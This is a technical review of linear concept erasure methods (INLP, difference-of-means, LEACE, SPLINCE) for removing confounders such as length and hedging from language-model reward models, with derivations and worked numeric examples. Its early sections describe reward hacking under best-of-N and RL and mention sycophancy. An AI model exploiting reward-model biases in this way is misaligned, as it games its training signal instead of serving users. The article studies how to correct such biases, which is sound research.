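# Linear concept erasure for removing confounders from reward models

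## Reward models, confounders and the idea of erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure edits a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each input. These numbers carry information about the input, such as a text's topic or length. Erasure changes them so that a linear predictor, which can only take a weighted sum of them, can no longer recover a chosen concept. Researchers developed the technique largely to stop classifiers from using a person's gender or race. Since 2024 they have tried related methods on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models often give extra points for length or a confident tone because such features were associated with preferred answers in the training data.

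### How preferences become a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people or other AI models compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Finally, developers optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, it is used for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. There is no answer key for these, so developers can't use one to detect a score that rests on the wrong feature.

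Training needs a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, the model puts the probability that A wins at

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. The network learns by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs, which makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula. Preference data therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out. A score of 7 means nothing by itself; a lead of one point over another answer to the same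 prompt does.

The network is usually a language model with a new last layer. Where the old layer predicted the next word, developers put a reward head, a single linear layer with one number as its output. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write it as

r = w·h + b.

Here h is the final activation vector, typically a few thousand numbers that summarize the prompt and the response. The vector w holds one weight for each of those numbers, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. When two responses are compared, the constant cancels, so A's score minus B's is w·(h(A) − h(B)). Everything the earlier layers compute about a response affects the score only through this weighted sum.

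A reward model can score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one coordinate of h is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, another is the answer's length in hundreds of words, and the head has learned weights of 2 and 0.5 for these coordinates. A correct answer of 100 words scores 2.5, while a wrong answer of 600 words scores 3.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong answer has a 62% probability of being preferred.

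If the preferred response in the training pairs was more often the longer one, training will put a positive weight on length, because that makes the recorded choices more probable. The weight of 0.5 can therefore arise without bad intent or an error in the code. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind will not remove it, because the correlation is a property of the data and not a sampling accident. The imbalance does not have to be large. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that three preference datasets were each only slightly imbalanced towards longer answers, yet the scores of the reward models trained on them correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard reward model trained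 on a newer dataset.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model whose responses a reward model selects or helps train. The simplest way to improve its output without changing the policy itself is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method suffers from a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the top score belongs to a response the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. In practice, true quality usually rises and then falls while the reward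 model's score keeps climbing, a pattern called reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model it started from. The problem has a known solution. With π₀ for the reference model and π* for the best policy,

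π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimum multiplies the old probability of each response y to a prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Training moves towards this optimum, but nobody can compute it exactly for a language model because that would require a sum over every possible response.

In the made-up case, the long wrong answer scored half a point higher than the short correct one. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so a wrong answer that started out a hundred times rarer ends up more common. A shift that depends only on the prompt still cancels, as it did in training, but the scale of the rewards affects the policy, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every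 pair of responses alike and still lead to different policies. This matters for any correction that changes the spread of the scores along with their order.

The two uses are similar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-N already behaves as if it had a KL penalty, unless N grows exponentially. But picking the best of 16 answers cannot move a policy very far from its starting point, whereas long training with a small β can.

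### When length is a confounder and when it is information

A confounder is a response feature that a reward model rewards because it correlated with preferred answers in the data. Many papers call it a spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as purely spurious if expected true quality does not vary with it when the prompt and all other features of the response are held fixed. If quality does vary, they call the feature structurally relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward free of a spurious feature must give the same score when that feature changes and everything it does not influence stays the same. They call this counterfactual invariance.

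Length can be irrelevant to an answer's quality or part of it. An arithmetic solution that restates the question twice is longer but no better, while an answer that covers six of a drug's side effects instead of two is longer because it contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality that a judge sees into "desirability", which is independent of length and includes consistency and toxicity, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. Singhal and colleagues present evidence against length but allow that it may be a legitimate thing to optimize for, since longer answers can be more informative. Length will also often count as relevant under Lamparth and colleagues' test, simply because it correlates with quality over the responses at hand. Preference data alone may not show whether length is relevant, because a reward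 based on length itself and one based on the information that comes with it can fit the same comparisons.

This difficulty is smaller in the fairness work that erasure comes from, because law or ethics rules out using gender in a hiring decision, even where it happens to predict something. No such rule exists for length, and a correction that stops the reward from responding to length may also stop it from responding to some of what long answers contain. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for something narrower than neutrality, which is that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same. They test this on grade-school mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or long, and concede that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing. This is a real limitation, because open-ended writing is much of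 what reward models are used for.

### Concepts as directions

Erasure depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so there seems to be a single gender direction that leads from one word to its counterpart.

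*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and several of them represent numbers along a spiral when they add. The weak version has plenty of support, for features ranging from sentiment to political perspective, but finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't guarantee that another feature or model will have one. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers tested this with probes, small classifiers that try to read a concept from activations, on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at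 telling "my stone" from "your stone". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, therefore treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and not as a universal law.

The main theoretical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer of a language model, just before it predicts the next word. A reward head takes its input from the same place, but it replaces the layer that those arguments rely on. Whether a reward model represents a confounder such as length as a direction is therefore an open question that has to be measured for each model. The answer may also depend on whether "length" means the number of words or the amount of padding.

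Suppose it is a direction, and let p be a vector of length one that points along it. One simple way to find p is to average the activations of long responses, subtract the average for short ones, and rescale the result; this is the difference-of-means direction. The number p·h then tells how far a response's activation reaches along p. Erasing the direction means subtracting exactly that much:

h′ = h − (p·h) p.

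Afterwards, every response has a coordinate of zero along p, and the components perpendicular to p are unchanged. Researchers call this operation null-space projection. The reward head then scores h′ instead of h, with no retraining. In the made-up example, the length coordinate drops to zero, so the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one 0, and the correct answer now wins with a probability of 88%.

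Erasure is easy in this example because correctness and length have separate coordinates at right angles. In a real network they may overlap. If correct answers also tend to have larger components along p, the subtraction removes part of the correctness signal. It can also leave information about length in other directions, so a single projection does not guarantee linear guardedness, in which no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess.

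### From gendered words to reward heads

The idea of erasing a direction is older than reward models. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions among them, and removed those directions from the embeddings of words that ought to be neutral. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used trained classifiers to find the directions and projected them out repeatedly until no linear classifier could recover the attribute, a procedure known as INLP. It also applied the projection inside an already trained classifier, between the encoder and the last linear layer, and a reward model has the same structure. *LEACE* (2023) gave a formula, least-squares concept erasure, that achieves linear guardedness in one step with the smallest possible change to the activations, and used it among other things to reduce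 gender bias in the text embeddings of the language model BERT.

Work on reward models began with *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a linear probe inside a reward model to detect signs of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and lowered the reward where it found them. Fein and colleagues instead projected difference-of-means directions out of the final activation h of five reward models. In June 2026, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited the reward head, removing several unwanted directions from w at once. For an orthogonal projection the two edits are equivalent, because the product w·h is the same whichever vector loses the component. BiasReducer followed in September, with separate edits for length, confidence, sycophancy and other attributes, and a rule for choosing among them on each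 new dataset. Its edit formula is modelled on linear concept erasure. None of these studies applies LEACE itself to a reward model, so the theorems about LEACE and the measurements on reward models concern related but different methods.

Any such edit needs three checks. The first is whether the feature is gone, or whether a more flexible predictor can still find it when a linear one cannot. The second is whether the reward model still scores better answers above worse ones, including those that are better partly because they say more. The third is whether the policy improves, which a good result on a fixed set of test pairs does not show. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a simple length penalty, its responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

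## How the erasing projection is computed

All the methods below remove at least one direction from the activation, but they differ in how they choose the direction and what they put in its place. A small example, adapted from one in *LEACE*, shows the differences. Suppose a reward model's final activation has two coordinates, h = (x₁, x₂), and the reward head has weights (1, 1), so the reward is x₁ + x₂. The second coordinate is 1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The first coordinate mixes quality with length. It equals x₂ + 1 for a long response and x₂ − 1 for a short one. The four combinations of quality and length are equally common.

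The activations are then (2, 1) for a long good response, (0, 1) for a short good one, (0, −1) for a long bad one and (−2, −1) for a short bad one. Their rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so a long response scores two points more than a short one of the same quality. The covariance matrix of the activations is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. If z is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, the covariance of h with z is c = (0.5, 0), so only the first coordinate correlates with length.

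### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP finds its directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the direction of its weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project out its weights too.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats a guess of the majority class.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the successive projections are equivalent to a single projection. For a yes/no concept, each round removes one dimension. For a continuous concept, a linear regression replaces the classifier.

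In the example, the best linear classifier of length uses x₁ − x₂, which is exactly 1 for long responses and −1 for short ones. Projecting out this direction replaces both coordinates with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. That average is still higher for long responses (0.5) than for short ones (−0.5), so a second classifier can still detect length. The reward hasn't changed, because the head's weights (1, 1) are at right angles to the direction that INLP removed. The second round removes the only direction left, which sets every activation to zero and erases the information about quality along with length.

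This happens because a classifier's weights point in the direction that separates the classes best, which is usually not the direction in which their averages differ. Here x₂ by itself contains no information about length, but the classifier gives it a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the part of x₁ that reflects quality. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point to a further problem with support vector machines, the classifiers used in the original INLP experiments. Their direction depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes, so it may not reflect how most of the data are distributed.

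The extra rounds can delete more dimensions than necessary. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds where one projection along the difference of means was enough. *LEACE* reports a harder case, removing 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left a linear classifier able to predict the tags better than chance.

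INLP did better than the single projection on some measures in the word-embedding experiments. Its embeddings correlated more strongly with human ratings of word similarity (0.489 against 0.373) and showed less gender bias on two of three association tests. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the single projection with random ones, they got the same gains. The improvement therefore came from deleting dimensions in general and had little to do with gender.

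### Why one direction is enough for a yes/no concept

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without the concept. The difference-of-means projection removes the direction μ₁ − μ₀ from every activation, which makes the two averages equal. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) for long responses and (−1, 0) for short ones, so the projection maps every activation (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂).

Equal averages are exactly what linear guardedness requires. *LEACE* proved that three conditions are equivalent: the classes have the same average activation, every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept, and no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess. The proof is short for a yes/no concept. Let q be the share of responses with z = 1. Then

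Cov(h, z) = E[hz] − E[h]E[z] = qμ₁ − q(qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The covariance with the concept is therefore zero exactly when the averages are equal, and otherwise it points in the same direction as the difference between them. In the example, 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0), which is c.

Now suppose both classes have the same average activation, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss, such as squared error or log loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average output is also the same for both classes. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss on each class is at least as large as the loss from always guessing that average output, so the constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

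The converse follows from considering a logistic regression that starts with all its weights at zero and predicts q, the best constant guess. The gradient of its average log loss with respect to the weights is E[(q − z)h] = −Cov(h, z). If the covariance isn't zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant. Guardedness rules this out, so the covariance must be zero. *LEACE* extends the result to any number of classes and shows that guardedness also holds exactly when every linear function of h, including a reward head, has the same average in each class.

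The guarantee covers convex losses, so it does not extend to accuracy. Suppose that after the projection the long responses lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and the short ones at −1, −1, −1 and 3. The outlier in each group brings that group's average to zero, so no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess in log loss or squared error. But the rule "positive means long" still classifies six of the eight responses correctly.

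Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised this weakness and proposed replacing the means with Tukey medians, a many-dimensional version of the median. They proved a lower bound on how many errors any linear classifier must then make, but the bound shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 250 examples per class and 4,000 dimensions, it guarantees only one error. Tukey medians are also slow to compute in high dimensions, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend using the means in practice.

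### LEACE: measure one way, subtract another

Erasure requires only that the linear map send c to zero. That still leaves a choice of what to put in place of the lost component. The difference-of-means projection sets x₁ to zero, although x₂ predicts half of its variance. LEACE makes use of such correlations and picks the map with the smallest mean squared change:

1. Compute the average activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ and the covariance c with the concept.
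2. Whiten the activations by multiplying h − μ by W = Σ^(−1/2). Every direction now has a variance of one, and no two coordinates correlate.
3. Take the component of the whitened activation that lies along Wc.
4. Undo the whitening for this component and subtract it from h.

If Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc (or onto the span of several such vectors) and W⁺ is the inverse of the whitening, the formula is

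h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

When Σ has no inverse, W and W⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which leave directions without any variance alone. For a single yes/no concept and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − c · [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c].

The vector Σ⁻¹c contains the weights of the least-squares regression that predicts the concept from the activation. LEACE uses this regression, the best linear predictor, to estimate how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. INLP uses a predictor's direction for both steps, and the difference-of-means projection uses the difference of means.

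In the example, Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] and Σ⁻¹c = (0.5, −0.5). The fraction equals 2(x₁ − x₂), so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0) and maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1. For the difference-of-means projection, it is the average of x₁², which is 2. The resulting rewards are as follows.

| Response | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Difference of means | LEACE |
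|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Short, good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, bad | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Short, bad | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The reward is 2x₂ after LEACE and x₂ after the difference-of-means projection, so the two methods rank responses identically but on different scales. Best-of-N would pick the same responses with either, but a policy trained at the same β would move further under LEACE's scores. LEACE also keeps the original four-point gap between good and bad responses of equal length, while the difference-of-means projection halves it. The rankings match because this example has only two coordinates, so only x₂ remains once the length direction is removed. With thousands of coordinates, the two methods can rank responses differently.

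If the remaining subspace is fixed in advance, an orthogonal projection does the least harm because it moves each activation to the nearest point in that subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues argued for orthogonal projection on these grounds. *LEACE* points out that the subspace need not be fixed, because guardedness determines which direction the map deletes but not where it sends everything else.

An orthogonal projection can raise a model's prediction loss much more than LEACE does when edits accumulate across layers. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removed the same directions. Deleting random directions instead left the loss at 0.69. A reward model's final activation needs only one edit, so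 the gap there should be smaller.

LEACE's slanted projection changes activations less on average, but it can lengthen an activation vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some of the language models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Mixing the LEACE matrix with just enough of the orthogonal one to stop the total variance from growing fixed this. Any such mixture still sends c to zero, so it erases the concept as completely as either matrix alone.

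### SPLINCE and the refitted head

LEACE keeps the average change small without regard to what the activations are for, so it can still remove much of the quality signal when good answers tend to be long. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in the preprint), takes a label y that the user wants to protect and looks for the matrix P with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

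P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

The computation again whitens the activations, projects them, and undoes the whitening, but it now projects along the concept's direction and leaves the label's direction unchanged. Holstege and colleagues proved that this is the only solution that minimizes distortion. It exists only if the two directions differ. If raters cared only about length, for example, the directions would be the same, and no map could erase length while keeping the activations' covariance with the raters' preferences.

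For a reward model, y could be correctness or human preference, and the choice affects the projection. If y marks the good responses in the example, its covariance with the activations is (0.5, 0.5), and SPLINCE gives the same map as LEACE. The two maps are the same whenever the activations' covariances with the concept and with the label are orthogonal after whitening, as they are here because quality and length are unrelated.

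Now let y be the verdict of raters who prefer longer responses. They approve of 80% of long good responses, 60% of short good ones, 40% of long bad ones and 20% of short bad ones. The covariance of x with y becomes (0.3, 0.2), and SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (1.5x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1.25 and a reward of 2.5x₂. A third of the 0.3 comes from the raters' preference for length, and SPLINCE preserves that part too by making the first coordinate respond more strongly to quality. In two dimensions this only scales the scores, but in a real model it could strengthen some features more than others. A correctness label that is independent of length, if available, avoids the problem.

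Retraining the last layer makes much of this choice irrelevant. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, linear models refitted without regularization on the projected activations make identical predictions. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected activations, so the new weights can undo any difference between them. In the example, a head refitted after the difference-of-means projection has to put all its weight on the second coordinate, while a head refitted after LEACE could split that weight between the two coordinates.

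The theorem assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, and it does not apply if training penalizes large weights. But a reward head with thousands of weights may be able to rank every training pair correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further, so developers have to regularize or stop training early.

Refitting can also bring back part of the bias. In an experiment in *LEACE* that predicted professions from biographies, erasing gender reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158.

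Most work on reward models does not refit the head after erasure, so the choice of projection affects the scores. In the closest test outside reward modelling, Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last layer and kept the existing profession classifier. Accuracy was 81.3% before the edit, 78.4% after an orthogonal projection equivalent to the difference of means, and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. When they refitted the classifier, the three projections gave accuracies within 0.2 points of one another.

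SPLINCE outperforms LEACE and the orthogonal projection when the concept and label are strongly correlated. In a version of the data where gender and profession matched in 90% of cases, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance between activations and profession, and the orthogonal projection kept 0.1%.

Preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same, though. In Llama 2 7B, Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly a profession's factual gender, as in "waitress", changed the odds of the model continuing with "he" or "she". The odds ratio was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so the model relied on this information more after SPLINCE than before. They tested SPLINCE on classifiers and language models, not on reward models.

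### Which examples define the concept

These formulas all need examples with and without the concept, and those examples determine what the method treats as the concept. Fein and colleagues built contrast pairs that keep the question and the answer fixed. For hedging, one response states the answer directly and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For length, they took correct solutions, averaging 171 words, to grade-school math problems and had a language model rewrite them to an average of 477 words with the same final answer. They used the activation at the last token, just before the reward head.

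The pairing cancels whatever the two responses share, such as the topic and the difficulty of the question, but not the other changes that come with the edit. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and additional context, so the resulting direction represents those additions as well as the number of words. The person who writes the prompt therefore decides whether extra explanation counts as a confounder.

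For tests on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues instead used natural responses, sampling 64 for each of 293 prompts and comparing the two longest with the two shortest. Every prompt contributes equally to both sides, so differences between prompts still cancel. Differences in content between long and short answers to the same prompt remain, so the projection may remove some of the information that made the long answers useful.

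The guarantee of linear guardedness holds only for the distribution used to compute the averages. Erasing a direction computed from contrast pairs, such as rewritten mathematics solutions, prevents a linear predictor from recovering length among those solutions, but the averages for long and short chat responses may still differ. Contrast pairs are better at sparing legitimate content, while natural responses give a stronger guarantee about the responses the reward model will score.

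A concept that is guarded over a whole dataset may also still be predictable within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender can be unpredictable across all biographies but predictable among nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. For a reward model, the relevant groups are the responses to each prompt, because best-of-N chooses among them. Subtracting each prompt's average activation and average length before computing c removes the differences between prompts, but the resulting projection removes the covariance between activations and length only on average over prompts, not within each one.

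*LEACE* shows that the same formula works for continuous concepts such as length, with c as the covariance between activation and length, but the guarantee then covers only squared error. The result also depends on how length is measured. Removing the covariance with the word count leaves a covariance with the logarithm of the word count unless the two covariance vectors point in the same direction. A user who cares about both can erase both, which removes a second dimension from the activations.

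One advantage of length is that the reward model's user always knows it. *LEACE* includes an "oracle" version for such cases, which regresses the activations on the known concept and keeps the residuals:

h′ = h − Cov(h, z) Var(z)⁻¹ (z − E[z]).

Erasing length using its known count changes the activations even less than ordinary LEACE, which has to estimate the concept from h. If the linear head is left unchanged, this amounts to regressing the reward on length and subtracting the fitted line. Hedging and agreement have no such count, so a user would need a label for every new response.

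### Several concepts and partial strength

Removing several directions by subtracting the component along each one separately doesn't work if they aren't at right angles, and they rarely are. For example, suppose p₁ and p₂ have length one, p₁·p₂ = 0.5, and the activation equals p₁. Subtracting its components along both directions gives p₁ − p₁ − 0.5p₂ = −0.5p₂, which contains part of the second concept when the result should be zero.

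Fein and colleagues avoid this with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which subtracts from the second direction its component along the first, rescales the remainder to length one, and treats each further direction the same way. The order doesn't affect the result if every direction is removed with the same strength, because the projection depends only on the space that the directions span. LEACE needs no separate orthogonalization step because it takes all the covariances at once, as the columns of a matrix. Erasing a concept with n classes removes at most n − 1 dimensions, which is why erasing the 18 part-of-speech tags removes 17.

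The strength of the correction can also vary. With a factor α, the projection becomes

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α to 1 removes the component along p completely, and setting it to 0.5 halves the component. Setting α to 1.5 reverses the component and halves its size, so a feature that used to raise the reward through p now lowers it by half as much. Fein and colleagues used α = 1 except when they corrected the reward for stated confidence, where the best value differed between reward models.

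Any value of α other than 1 gives up linear guardedness completely, because the component is only rescaled and a newly trained linear probe can predict the concept just as well by adjusting its weight. The existing reward head's weights are fixed, so its reliance on this direction does shrink in proportion to 1 − α. Partial strength can therefore be used to tune the reward, but it doesn't partially erase the concept.

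### Fitting from a few hundred examples

Fein and colleagues mostly fitted their directions on about 500 examples per dataset, while a final activation may have 4,000 coordinates. A difference of means can still be computed from that few examples, but it's noisy. With 250 independent examples per class and coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the error in each coordinate of the difference is about 0.09. Over 4,000 coordinates, the error vector has a length of about 5.7. If the true difference were also 5.7 long, the estimated direction would be about 45 degrees off, and projecting it out would leave roughly 70% of the true difference.

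Noise is less of a problem in real networks, because their coordinates are correlated and the noise has fewer directions in which to spread. Contrast pairs reduce it further, since only the variation in the differences within pairs matters, and adding the same hedging phrase to every answer probably shifts the activations in much the same way each time.

The covariance matrix that LEACE and SPLINCE need is much harder to estimate. For 4,000 coordinates it has about eight million distinct entries, and 500 examples vary in at most 499 directions. With so few examples, a linear predictor can usually fit the concept labels perfectly, even if they are random. The regression inside LEACE then partly fits noise, so the erasure looks perfect on the 500 examples, but LEACE can subtract a very wrong amount on new responses.

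An error in Σ doesn't by itself prevent erasure, because erasure depends only on whether the map sends the true c to zero, and the error doesn't change which direction the map deletes. But it does mean that LEACE no longer makes the smallest possible change, which is its main advantage, and it can magnify any error in c. Errors in c affect every method, including the difference of means.

LEACE has worked in practice when fitted on fewer examples than dimensions. Holstege and colleagues fitted it to Llama 2 7B's representations, which have 4,096 dimensions, using 2,409 prompts about 219 professions, and tested it on 101 other professions. The effect of gender stereotypes on the odds of "he" against "she" fell from a factor of 3.6 to 0.85, close to the value of 1 that means no effect. The language-model experiments in *LEACE* used far more data, about four million tokens for each fit.

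A developer can make the covariance estimate more stable in two ways. The first is to compute it from as many ordinary responses as the reward model can process, since it requires no concept labels, and keep the labelled pairs for c. The second is to add a constant λ to every variance on the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. With λ at zero this is LEACE, and as λ grows the map approaches the difference-of-means projection. The map deletes the same direction whatever the value of λ. With 500 examples and thousands of coordinates, a large λ or the plain difference of means is the safer choice.

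A fit can look perfect on the examples used to compute it, so measuring how much of the concept it missed requires new prompts. Fein and colleagues computed the length direction from 293 open-ended prompts and tested it on 512 others.

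## What is proved about the reward after erasure

The theorems about erasure concern a reward model's activations, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning use only its score. At the last layer, the theorems are easy to extend to the score because it is a weighted sum of the activations.

### Erasure as a new reward head

As before, w is the reward head, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the final activations, and c is their covariance with the concept. Applying the head to the output of LEACE gives

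r′ = w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (w·c) · [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c].

This is still a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The new weights are

w′ = w − Σ⁻¹c · (w·c) / (c·Σ⁻¹c),

and the new constant leaves the average reward unchanged. A developer can compute w′ once and save it in place of w, without ever editing an activation. The shortcut works only at the last layer. If the edit comes earlier, the remaining layers process the changed activations nonlinearly, and in general no new head can reproduce the effect.

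The covariance of any linear reward v·h with the concept is v·c. For the new head it is

w′·c = w·c − (c·Σ⁻¹c)(w·c) / (c·Σ⁻¹c) = 0.

After erasure, responses with a yes/no confounder get the same average reward on the fitting data as responses without it. In the two-coordinate example of length and quality, w = (1, 1) and c = (0.5, 0), so w′ = (0, 2) and the reward becomes 2x₂, the same as when LEACE edited the activations.

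The difference-of-means projection also amounts to a new head, w − c(w·c)/(c·c), which is (0, 1) in the example. BiasReducer uses this form with an adjustable strength λ. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed budget. The edit removes the covariance completely only if the chosen λ is 1. Their c is the covariance with the output of a learned detector for length or confidence, so even at λ = 1 the result applies only to the detector's output, which may differ from the attribute itself.

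### The closest head with zero covariance

Many heads satisfy v·c = 0, including v = 0, which gives every response the same score. Of all these heads, LEACE's changes the rewards least in mean square. To see why, let v be any head with v·c = 0 and let d = w − v be the change. Then d·c = w·c, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(w·c)² = (d·c)² ≤ (d·Σd)(c·Σ⁻¹c).

The variance of the change in reward is d·Σd. The mean squared change is smallest when the constant keeps the average reward fixed, and it then equals this variance. A head with zero covariance must therefore change the rewards by at least (w·c)²/(c·Σ⁻¹c) in mean square. Equality requires d to be a multiple of Σ⁻¹c, and the condition d·c = w·c fixes the multiple, which gives w′. If Σ is invertible, w′ is the only such head that attains this minimum.

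The theorem in *LEACE* includes this result as a special case. It holds for any quadratic form used to measure the size of an edit, including forms that ignore some directions. One such form measures only the change in w·h, so the same map is optimal for both the activations and the reward.

The bound also implies that LEACE removes a share ρ²/R² of the reward's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the concept, and R² is the share of the concept's variance that the best linear predictor explains. Singhal and colleagues measured three correlations between reward and length, the highest of which was 0.72. If a linear predictor explained 90% of the variance in length for that model, erasure would remove 58% of the variance in reward, and the standard deviation would fall by about a third. Subtracting a regression on the known length would remove 52% of the variance.

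A smaller spread in the reward acts like a larger β, so a policy trained on the corrected reward stays closer to its starting point even if the correction doesn't change which responses score higher. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the reward's scale before and after a correction. They also define a version of their correction that restores the original scale, so the two effects can be separated.

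The difference-of-means head is instead the closest to w in Euclidean distance, which can be a poor guide to how much the rewards change. Suppose the head in the example had weights (−0.5, 1), so that a long response scored one point less than a short one of equal quality. The variance of the reward would be 0.5, which LEACE would lower to 0.25 and the difference-of-means projection would raise to 1. LEACE can never increase the variance of the reward on the fitting data, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps.

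These results do not imply that w′ is the most accurate head. Mean squared change treats a shift in reward the same whether it corrects a wrong ranking or makes a correct one wrong, and the derivation does not use response quality.

### A probe penalty with the coefficient worked out

The regression inside LEACE is itself a probe for the concept:

S(h) = E[z] + c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ).

The variance of S is c·Σ⁻¹c, and its covariance with the reward is w·c, the same as that of the concept itself. The corrected reward is therefore

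r′ = r − λ(S − E[z]), with λ = Cov(r, S) / Var(S).

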